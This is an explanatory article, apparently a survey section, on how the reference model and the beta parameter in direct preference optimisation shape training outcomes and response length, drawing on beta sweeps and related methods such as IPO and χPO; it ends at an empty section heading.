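# The reference model and response length in direct preference optimisation

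## What DPO learns from the reference model and beta

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one reply to be better. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers were using at the time to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. DPO needs no separate model to score replies and generates no text during training, and it soon came into wide use.

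Throughout training, DPO compares the model with a frozen reference model, and a parameter called beta controls how strongly this comparison limits changes to the model being trained. Researchers disagree about which model should serve as the reference, and some argue against using one at all. They also disagree about why models trained with DPO often write longer replies that are no better. The two disputes are mathematically related, because the reference model and beta together determine how much a slight preference for long replies in the training data affects the trained model. Much of the original evidence dates from 2024 and comes from models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards.

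### From preference pairs to the loss

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It is a probability distribution π(y|x) over replies y to a prompt x. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, on example replies. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the SFT model. Developers then collect preference pairs. In the original recipe, the SFT model generates two replies to each prompt and human labellers mark the one they prefer. The preferred reply is called the chosen reply, y⁺, and the other is the rejected reply, y⁻.

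To turn such marks into something a model can learn from, DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score, the reward r(x,y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

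If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred 50% of the time. The response with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that it maximises

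average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, β is beta, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the replies the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so the penalty keeps the policy close to such text. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring replies.

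DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Dividing through by −β and collecting terms turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that distribution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

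The best policy's probability for each reply is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over every possible reply, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A real language model has too many possible replies for anyone to compute this sum, so the formula had been of little practical use.

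The way round it is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log[ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Any reward function thus corresponds to an optimal policy, and the policy reveals the reward up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only their difference, and the term cancels. What remains is a probability of preference that contains nothing but the policy, the reference model and beta. Fitting it to the data by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss for one pair:

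L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

A reply's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. The implicit reward is beta times the log-ratio, and is the score that DPO in effect assigns to the reply. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(margin), averaged over the pairs.

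Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this shortcut loses no generality. As long as the reference model gives every reply a probability above zero, an implicit reward can represent any set of Bradley–Terry preferences. The choice of reference therefore does not limit which preferences DPO can fit in principle, but it does change the policy that results from fitting them.

The gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the policy, makes the reference model's part in this more precise. For one pair it is

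∇L = −β · σ(−margin) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) is a weight between 0 and 1. (The appendix of the 2023 paper reverses the sign of σ's argument; the main text is correct.) A pair that the implicit reward orders correctly with a margin of 2 has a weight of about 0.12, and a pair that it orders wrongly by the same amount has a weight of about 0.88. The reference model does not appear in the bracket. It is constant with respect to the policy's parameters, so it affects a step only through the weight, by determining when a pair counts as learned.

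The weight matters in practice. The 2023 experiments also tested a cruder method that only raises the log-probability of chosen replies and lowers that of rejected ones. When trained to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model produced long strings of the repeated word "when". Because this method removes both the reference model and the weight, the result doesn't show whether a method with another way of limiting the updates could work without a reference model.

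### The usual reference, and which way beta points

The reference model is nearly always a frozen copy of the SFT model from which the policy starts. Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model wherever one was available, because the replies in the preference pairs came from it. They had no such model for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue data, so they fine-tuned a pretrained model, Pythia-2.8B, on the chosen replies alone so that the reference would at least give reasonable probability to text of that kind. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) also describes the SFT model as both the typical reference and the model that DPO trains.

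The policy and reference are identical at the first step, so every log-ratio and margin is zero, the loss is log 2 (about 0.693) and every pair has a weight of one half. If the raw pretrained model were the reference instead, each margin would start at beta times the change that supervised fine-tuning had already made to the log-probability gap between the two replies. Some pairs would then count as partly learned, or as badly wrong, before the first step. Because the reference is frozen, its probabilities for the training replies never change, so a developer can compute them once in advance and then unload the reference model.

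A higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The optimal policy contains r/β, so a smaller beta gives the reward more weight relative to the reference model's probabilities. The loss can seem to imply the opposite, because beta multiplies the log-ratios there, but a larger multiplier means that a smaller difference between them produces the same margin. At beta 0.5, a margin of 0.2 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 0.4. At beta 0.1, the same margin requires a difference of 2, so the policy has to move five times as far from the reference.

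Papers do not always state the direction of beta's effect correctly. Liu and colleagues correctly treat beta as the strength of the constraint elsewhere, but at one point they describe a positive correlation between that strength and how often the policy gives the better reply the higher probability. Their own figures show this accuracy rising as beta falls. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a DPO variant with separate weights for individual tokens, has the direction right and describes values of around 0.1 as usual. The original DPO experiments also used 0.1 by default, and 0.5 for summarisation, with little tuning.

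Beta also multiplies the whole DPO gradient, so changing it changes the size of the training steps. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that, at a fixed learning rate, the policy hardly moves from the reference when beta is very small, moves furthest at some intermediate value, and moves less again as beta rises further. The rule that a lower beta keeps the policy less close to the reference therefore describes the optimum that training aims at, and a run of fixed length with a fixed learning rate may stop well short of that optimum.

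### A prompt with two possible replies

A small example shows what the formula for the optimal policy implies for length. Suppose a prompt has exactly two possible replies, one short and one long, and that the reference model writes the long one 30% of the time, while labellers prefer it 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

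With only two replies, the formula reduces to a statement about odds, in which Z(x) again drops out:

log-odds of the long reply under the optimal policy = log-odds under the reference + (reward gap)/β

At beta 0.5, the reward gap adds 0.4 to the log-odds, and the optimal policy writes the long reply about 39% of the time. At beta 0.1, it adds 2.0, and the share rises to 76%. At beta 0.05, it adds 4.0, and the share reaches 96%. The table compares these figures with those for a reference model that already writes the long reply 70% of the time.

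| Beta | Optimal share of long replies, reference at 30% | Optimal share of long replies, reference at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 99% |

The labellers preferred the longer reply only 55% of the time, but at the usual beta of 0.1, this slight preference turns a model that mostly wrote short replies into one that mostly writes long ones. This follows from the objective, which rewards the policy for writing whichever reply scores higher. Only the penalty stops the policy from doing so every time, and as beta approaches zero, the optimal share of long replies approaches 100%. The derivation does not distinguish a preference for length from a preference for quality. The shift is an improvement if the 55% reflects better answers, but the same arithmetic would also amplify a habit of favouring longer text.

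The reference model matters about as much here as the labels do. Raising its probability from 30% to 70% adds 1.7 to the log-odds, compared with the 2.0 that the labels add at beta 0.1. As beta falls, the labels affect the result more relative to the reference model.

The example also shows that DPO can fit the labels without making the preferred reply the more likely one. At beta 0.5 with the 30% reference, the implicit reward ranks the long reply above the short one, as the labellers do, but the policy still writes the short reply most of the time. Liu and colleagues describe this as a general feature of DPO, since a correct ranking by implicit reward does not guarantee that the better reply is more probable. The loss alone also doesn't show how far the policy has moved from the reference. In all six cells of the table, the lowest loss that training can reach is 0.688, barely below the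 starting value of 0.693. For the 30% reference, the KL divergence from the reference at that point is about 0.02 at beta 0.5 and about 1.0 at beta 0.05. Kruzhilov reports that real training runs with nearly identical loss curves can also differ several-fold in KL divergence.

These numbers rest on assumptions that no actual run satisfies: training reaches the optimum exactly, the label frequencies are known, and only two replies are possible. At the optimum, 55% of the labels pull towards the long reply with a weight of 0.45 and 45% pull the other way with a weight of 0.55, so the two pulls cancel. Real datasets usually hold only one label for each pair. For such a pair taken alone, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without limit, and the policy stops only because training ends or other pairs influence the same network. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods,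 Raheja and Pochhi (2026) make the related point that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution and does not actively restrain the policy on the way there. The 55% in the example is best read as a tendency across many prompts, which a network can learn without seeing the same pair twice. The direction of the effect still holds in real training, but the exact percentages apply only to the idealised case.

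### Real replies are sums over tokens

The example treated each reply as a single unit. A language model in fact writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on what came before. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, so the log-ratio of a reply with T tokens is

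log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = Σ log[ π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ], for t = 1 to T

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. The last token, y_T, is the end-of-sequence token, with which the model ends its reply. It counts in the sum like any other, so a preference label bears on the decision to stop at that point as well as on the words.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived DPO afresh at this level. They model the writing of a reply as a series of choices, each with its own reward, that ends at the end-of-sequence token. The result is the same loss, with one sum over the tokens of the chosen reply and another over those of the rejected reply. In place of Z(x), a term for the value of the prompt cancels between them. They conclude that a DPO-trained model has an interpretable score for every token, even though the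 labels refer only to whole replies. (Their summary of the original derivation omits the division by beta in the optimal policy, a slip that would confuse anyone trying to work out the direction of beta from it.)

The formula does not divide the sum of the per-token log-ratios by the number of tokens, T. Suppose a policy raises the probability of each token by 1% on average relative to the reference, which is a log-ratio of about 0.01 per token. A reply of 300 tokens then has a total log-ratio of about 3, and a reply of 100 tokens has a total of about 1. At beta 0.1, this alone produces a difference in implicit reward of about 0.2, as large as the entire reward gap in the two-reply example. If the average log-ratio per token is negative, the longer reply gets the lower implicit reward. Length normalisation, which divides the sum by the number of tokens, removes this dependence, but the result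 is no longer the quantity that the derivation produced.

### UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval 2

Many experiments on these questions use the same training data and the same test, both of which rely on GPT-4 as a judge. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and four replies to each from a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to open models of 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 then assessed the four replies to each instruction together, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For DPO, researchers mostly use a binarised version of about 64,000 pairs, with one better-scored and one worse-scored reply for each instruction.

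The replies in UltraFeedback are long, averaging 305 tokens against 95 in Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness data. To avoid confusing style with quality, UltraFeedback uses models of several sizes from the same families, so that the same style would appear at different levels of quality. As a check on the labels, a reward model trained on the GPT-4 scores alone agreed with human preferences 67% of the time on average across four other datasets, where chance would give 50%. The scores therefore predict human judgement, but only loosely. The original argument for using the SFT model as the reference is also weaker here, because it assumed that the SFT model had written the replies, and a mixture of other models wrote these.

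AlpacaEval 2 is an automatic test of instruction-following with 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Judges of this kind tend to favour longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, unless its prompt mentioned concision.

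Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by asking the baseline model to answer either as briefly as possible or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when asked to be brief and 64.3% when asked for detail.

Their remedy is a statistical adjustment. For each tested model they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

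P(judge favours the model) = σ( model term + φ · tanh( length difference / its standard deviation ) + instruction term )

The model term captures how good the tested model is relative to the baseline. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline. The middle term accounts for length. It uses the length of the tested model's reply minus that of the baseline's, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on that model. The tanh function levels off, so further increases in length bring smaller and smaller gains. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would be if both models' replies were equally long. A model compared with itself still scores 50%. A mild penalty on φ guards against developers truncating a model's replies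 to instructions it handles badly so that the regression attributes the losses to length.

With the adjustment, the baseline's scores under the brief and detailed instructions ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The brief answers may still score lower partly because they can leave out things the reader needs. An older version of GPT-4, whose replies were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Dubois and colleagues also compared the resulting rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Researchers adopted the adjusted figure mainly because of this comparison, but the improvement is uncertain because the p-value for the difference was 0.07 and Arena voters may themselves reward surface features.

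The regression corrects only for the average effect of length on the verdicts. If GPT-4 Turbo also favours lists or a particular tone, that advantage stays in the model term. When the training labels come from GPT-4 and the verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo, as in a typical experiment with UltraFeedback, DPO can train a policy to write in a style that raises its test score. The adjusted win rate also doesn't measure reply length. A policy that doubles the length of its replies without improving their quality can keep the same length-controlled score, and the change will show only in the average reply length, which the AlpacaEval leaderboard lists separately.

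## The case for keeping the starting model and tuning beta

The easiest reference model to obtain is the SFT model from which training starts, because the developer already has it. Beta controls the size of the penalty for moving away from this model. If the penalty limits how much DPO can improve on the SFT model, a lower beta lets the policy move further from the same reference. A disappointing result at the usual beta of 0.1 therefore does not yet show that the reference is wrong.

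### A sweep of beta on two 7-billion-parameter models

Liu and colleagues tested this in 2024 on two open SFT models: mistral-7b, the starting point of the chat model Zephyr, and tulu-2-7b, a version of Llama 2 from the Tulu 2 project. The Zephyr and Tulu 2 projects had both used DPO with a beta of 0.1. Liu and colleagues trained each model for three passes over the binarised UltraFeedback pairs, with a frozen copy of its starting version as the reference, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. For each beta, the table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the ranking accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy assigns the chosen reply a higher probability than the rejected one.

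| Beta | mistral-7b, win rate | mistral-7b, ranking accuracy | tulu-2-7b, win rate | tulu-2-7b, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57% | 0.435 | 8.50% | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 0.495 | 9.38% | 0.462 |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 0.513 | 9.96% | 0.483 |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 0.544 | 10.46% | 0.536 |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 0.605 | 7.86% | 0.605 |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | 0.704 | degenerate text | 0.680 |

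Choosing a better beta raised the gain from DPO by about a third for mistral-7b and more than doubled it for tulu-2-7b, without changing the reference model. But the useful range is narrow. At beta 0.01, the best setting for mistral-7b, tulu-2-7b scored worse than it had before DPO.

The scores are also noisy. The mistral-7b score dips at a beta of 0.05 before rising again, so the difference between 0.02 and 0.01 means little. A smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, also did best at 0.02, but its scores varied between 4.75% and 5.89% with no clear trend before it broke down at 0.001. GPT-4 was the only judge, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

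### Why a strong hold can block learning

At beta 0.1, mistral-7b gave the rejected reply the higher probability in about half of the held-out pairs, although its implicit reward ordered 72% of them correctly. Lowering beta to 0.005 raised the policy's ranking accuracy from 49.5% to 70.4%, but raised the accuracy of the implicit reward only to 77%. For tulu-2-7b, the accuracy of the implicit reward fell slightly, from 77% to 75%. A lower beta therefore did little to help the models learn the labels, and mainly helped what they had learned to overcome the reference model's ranking.

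Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out the exact condition. Let c be the amount by which the reference model favours the rejected reply:

c = log π_ref(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)

The policy's preference for the chosen reply is then

log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = (log-ratio of y⁺ − log-ratio of y⁻) − c

The policy ranks the pair correctly only if the gap between the log-ratios is at least c. The margin is β times that gap, so it has to reach βc, and the loss on the pair has to fall to −log σ(βc) or below.

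A gap of c = 20 can arise easily. Chen and colleagues note that chosen replies are usually the longer ones, and each extra token lowers the probability of the whole reply. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, twenty extra tokens produce this gap. The next table shows what the policy must achieve to reverse the ranking of such a pair. The last column gives the pair's remaining weight in the DPO gradient at that point.

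| Beta | Margin needed | Loss at that margin | Remaining weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |

If the starting model ranks a preference pair incorrectly, a high beta causes the pair to almost stop influencing training long before the policy ranks it correctly. When beta is low, the policy can correct the ranking with only a small reduction in the pair's loss from its starting value of 0.693.

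Even at the exact optimum, a high beta can also prevent the policy from reversing the reference model's preference for the rejected reply. If 70% of labellers prefer the chosen reply, the optimal policy adds ln(0.7/0.3)/beta to the reference model's log-odds for that reply. This is about 8.5 at beta 0.1 and 85 at beta 0.01, so if the reference model favours the rejected reply by 20 in log-odds, only the lower beta reverses the preference.

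In practice, training often stops well short of the optimum. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect optimisation would give the finished Zephyr model a ranking accuracy of between 90% and 100% on one dataset, depending on beta, but its actual accuracy was 42%. They also trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from wider margins on pairs already in the right order.

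Chen and colleagues regard this as a flaw in DPO and recommend stronger reference models and fresh training data. The condition is an equally good reason to lower beta, and ranking accuracy rose as expected in the sweep by Liu and colleagues. But ranking accuracy is a poor target in itself. The mistral-7b run with the highest accuracy, at beta 0.005, had the lowest win rate of the five DPO runs. When Chen and colleagues followed Pythia-2.8B through training, accuracy and win rate rose together at first, then win rate fell while accuracy kept rising.

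### Why a weak hold breaks models

A margin of 2 requires a gap of 20 between the two replies' log-ratios at beta 0.1, 200 at beta 0.01 and 400 at beta 0.005. The loss depends only on each reply's total log-ratio, so a policy can reach the same gap through small changes to the log-probabilities of hundreds of tokens or very large changes to those of a few.

For each token in mistral-7b's vocabulary, Liu and colleagues averaged the difference between its log-probability under the trained policy and under the reference model. A difference of −10 means that the policy gives the token about 1/22,000 of the probability that the reference gives it. Most tokens became slightly less likely, but a small share changed drastically, and that share grew as beta fell. The end-of-sequence token had one of the largest reductions, which could make replies longer.

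The KL penalty does little to prevent such reductions. Suppose the reference gives a token a 5% chance at some position, and the policy cuts this to almost nothing and raises the other tokens in proportion. The KL divergence at that position is then −ln(0.95), or about 0.05. It is hardly larger when the token's probability falls by a factor of 22,000 than when it falls by a factor of 100. At beta 0.01, the penalty is about 0.0005, while the reward gap is 0.20 for a reply that labellers prefer only 55% of the time.

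Liu and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of why models degenerate at low beta. Their evidence is correlational, because they did not test whether limiting the extreme changes prevents the degeneration. Other researchers have tried to restrain individual tokens directly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes one such method, TDPO, which applies the KL constraint to each token.

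### Quality rises and then falls with distance

The original DPO paper left open whether DPO suffers from over-optimisation, in which a training score keeps improving while real quality declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured this problem in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained policies against a second reward model that imitated it, and tracked the gold score as the policies moved away from their starting point.

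Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied overoptimisation in DPO and two related losses in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of beta, and asked GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. At low values of beta, which hold the model less tightly to the reference, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse.

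The curve that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF also fitted these results:

win rate ≈ d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constants a and b are fitted, and the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the fact that there is a peak. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest was more resistant to deterioration.

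A performance peak at a moderate distance from the starting model supports tuning beta, because the policy stops short of the peak if beta is too high and moves past it if beta is too low. The length of the run also matters, since a policy trained with a low beta may peak early and then get worse. The training loss does not show when this happens. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the DPO loss and the win rate, which also casts doubt on the common practice of choosing a checkpoint by its loss.

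### When every label is unanimous

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) object in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that beta may not restrain DPO at all. If everyone prefers one reply to another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite reward gap. Dividing that gap by any value of beta still gives infinity, so the optimal policy never writes the rejected reply. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so a reply that 80% of people would prefer can look like one that everyone prefers.

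"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that the KL penalty continues to work in RLHF because the separate reward model never fits the preference labels perfectly, so its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model and loses this protection.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability that the policy's reply beats a reply from the distribution that produced the data, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward is bounded. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the resulting loss in a simple form. With beta as the weight of the penalty, it is

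L_IPO = ( log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] − 1/(2β) )²

The IPO loss is smallest when the gap between the two log-ratios equals 1/(2β), which is 5 at beta 0.1 and 50 at beta 0.01. Widening the gap further raises the loss. If a share p of the labels favours one reply, the best gap is (2p − 1)/(2β). In the example of the long reply that labellers prefer 55% of the time, IPO at beta 0.1 adds 0.5 to the log-odds where DPO adds 2.0. IPO therefore raises the share of long replies from 30% to 41%, whereas DPO raises it to 76%.

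The objection is mathematically correct, but it concerns an optimum that training does not have to reach. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early also limits the overfitting. Their experiments use small artificial problems with only a few possible actions. The language models that Chen and colleagues trained were far from fitting their labels perfectly when the held-out loss was lowest. The objection still means that developers cannot tune beta separately from the learning rate and the number of steps.

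Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that IPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO at the same beta, and that the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. Part of the difference comes from the scale of the two losses. In their version of IPO, the best gap is (2p − 1)/β, which is about half of DPO's when the labels are nearly evenly split. The same beta therefore constrains the model more in IPO, so it is fairer to compare the two methods at equal KL divergence than at equal beta.

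*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the IPO loss controls only the probability of one reply relative to the other, so both can drift away from the reference together. DPO has the same weakness. However, a fall in the probability of chosen replies is not always a bad sign. If the SFT model learned from those same replies, their average log-ratio is approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which must become negative once the policy changes. In the summarisation experiments, win rates at first improved as this average fell and declined only after it had fallen further.

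### Whether KL is the right penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, accept the starting model as the reference but argue that KL divergence is too weak a measure of distance from it. They are concerned about replies that are rare in the data. The preference labels provide little information about these replies, so the learned reward for them may be badly wrong. A policy that favours them can then get worse while its training score improves.

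The logarithm in the KL divergence shrinks large ratios between the two models' probabilities. If the policy produces a reply 10% of the time and the reference produces it 0.01% of the time, the ratio is 1,000, but the reply adds only 0.1 × ln(1,000), or about 0.7, to the divergence. At beta 0.1, overestimating the reply's reward by 0.7 is enough to offset the penalty for this increase in probability.

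Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which depends on the average of the ratio itself, z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so a reply with a ratio of 100 contributes 100. The resulting method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), replaces log z with z + log z in the training loss. When the reward is large, the policy's probability for a reply grows roughly in proportion to the reward, rather than exponentially as under DPO.

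The number of labelled pairs χPO needs to match a given good policy provably depends on how well the data cover that one policy. Comparable results for methods with a KL penalty require data that cover every policy the training could produce. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, a common remedy, does not provide the same guarantee for realistic models.

The proof gives a reason to expect DPO to do badly when the data are thin, but it does not show that a well-tuned beta fails on ordinary datasets. It assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reference model wrote the replies. The experiments cover only one task, Reddit summarisation. χPO also does little to prevent the extreme reductions that Liu and colleagues observed, because when a reply becomes much less likely, z is close to zero and z + log z nearly equals log z.

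### Replies that the starting model did not write

When Rafailov and colleagues did not have the model that wrote the replies in their data, they fine-tuned another model on the chosen replies and used it as the reference. Developers who train on UltraFeedback usually skip this step, so their reference model does not match the models that wrote the replies.

With unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the mismatch would not change DPO's optimum, because the labels would determine every reward gap no matter how often each reply appeared. IPO's optimum would still depend on how the replies were sampled. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives an optimal policy for IPO that depends separately on the preferences, the reference model and the distribution the replies came from. IPO rewards a reply for its chance of beating the other replies in the data, so the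 same reply gets a higher reward when the others are weaker.

With limited data, the mismatch can affect DPO too. The SFT model's probabilities for text by other models may depend more on unfamiliar style or length than on quality. This could make c large for many pairs and favour a low beta, which may partly explain the best betas that Liu and colleagues found. They trained both of their main models on UltraFeedback and did not vary who wrote the replies.

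### Changing beta during training

A single beta keeps the model equally close to the reference model whether a preference is clear or doubtful. *β-DPO* (2024) instead sets beta for each batch of training pairs according to their margins, and filters out pairs with unusual margins to reduce the effect of wrong labels.

ε-DPO, a later method described in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), adjusts beta for each pair. The trainer estimates the policy that a slightly different beta would produce and checks whether the probability of the chosen reply, relative to the rejected one, moves consistently in one direction. The estimate needs no second training run because, in the formula for the optimal policy, changing beta only scales the difference between the policy's log-probabilities and the reference's, and both are already in memory. The paper reports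 better results than existing methods on general chatbot benchmarks and more improvement per unit of KL divergence.

*SP^2DPO* (2026) uses a language model's analysis of each preference pair's content to set that pair's beta before training, so that a serious safety violation can count differently from a small matter of style. It describes a larger beta as producing stronger updates, which is true in the first steps of training but not at the optimum. A developer who raises beta for the most important pairs may therefore get the opposite of the intended effect if training runs long enough.

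### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments confirm that beta matters, but the preferred value differs between them. In *DiffCoT* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning, 0.1 was the best of four settings for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B. On one test, Qwen3-4B scored 90.2% at beta 0.1 and 87.2% at 0.05. *TrueBrief* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write faithful summaries and chose 0.5, though the faithfulness scores for betas between 0.2 and 0.6 differed by less than 0.02.

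Two other sweeps of beta found similarly small effects. For clinical notes, *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) favours 0.05, but the differences between betas were tiny compared with the variation in the measurements. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) chose 0.2 for recognising paraphrases and calls the differences modest.

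A low beta can do damage that a chat benchmark would miss. *Antislop* (2025) used DPO to stop the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from overusing a list of 1,000 words and phrases. At a beta of 1.0, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but DPO suppressed only about 75% of the list. Lower betas markedly reduced quality. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave 1,701 confident false answers to about 22,000 questions at a beta of 0.05, up from 1,595 at 0.20. The increase was small, but the number rose each time beta was lowered.

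Much lower values of beta worked when the policy trained on its own replies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested online DPO, in which the policy writes new replies during training and a judge model labels them. The lowest beta tested, 0.002, gave the highest quality rating, so the best value may be lower still. Such a weak constraint may have worked because the judge kept labelling new replies as the policy changed.

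In the largest of these studies, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied both beta and the learning rate. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and scored them on eleven benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the best would win about 85% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO had improved the SFT model by 176 points, but the worst settings left the model scoring lower than it had before DPO.

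Mahadik and colleagues found that a beta of 0.01 gave the best overall result at every model size on Dolci, a recent open dataset. This was the lowest value they tested, and the values they tested on every model went no higher than 0.04, so the study supports values well below 0.1 but doesn't compare them directly with 0.1. When they replaced Dolci with UltraFeedback and kept the same SFT models, the best beta rose to 0.02 or 0.04 at four of the five sizes. For the two largest models, the combination of learning rate and beta that was best on Dolci was the worst of the nine they compared on UltraFeedback.

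Settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes either. Choosing by validation loss gave poor results, as the setting with the lowest loss fell, on average, about halfway between the best and the worst on the benchmarks. Short trial runs were a better guide, as the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. Each setting had only one training run, so some differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

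## The case for a stronger, combined or updated reference

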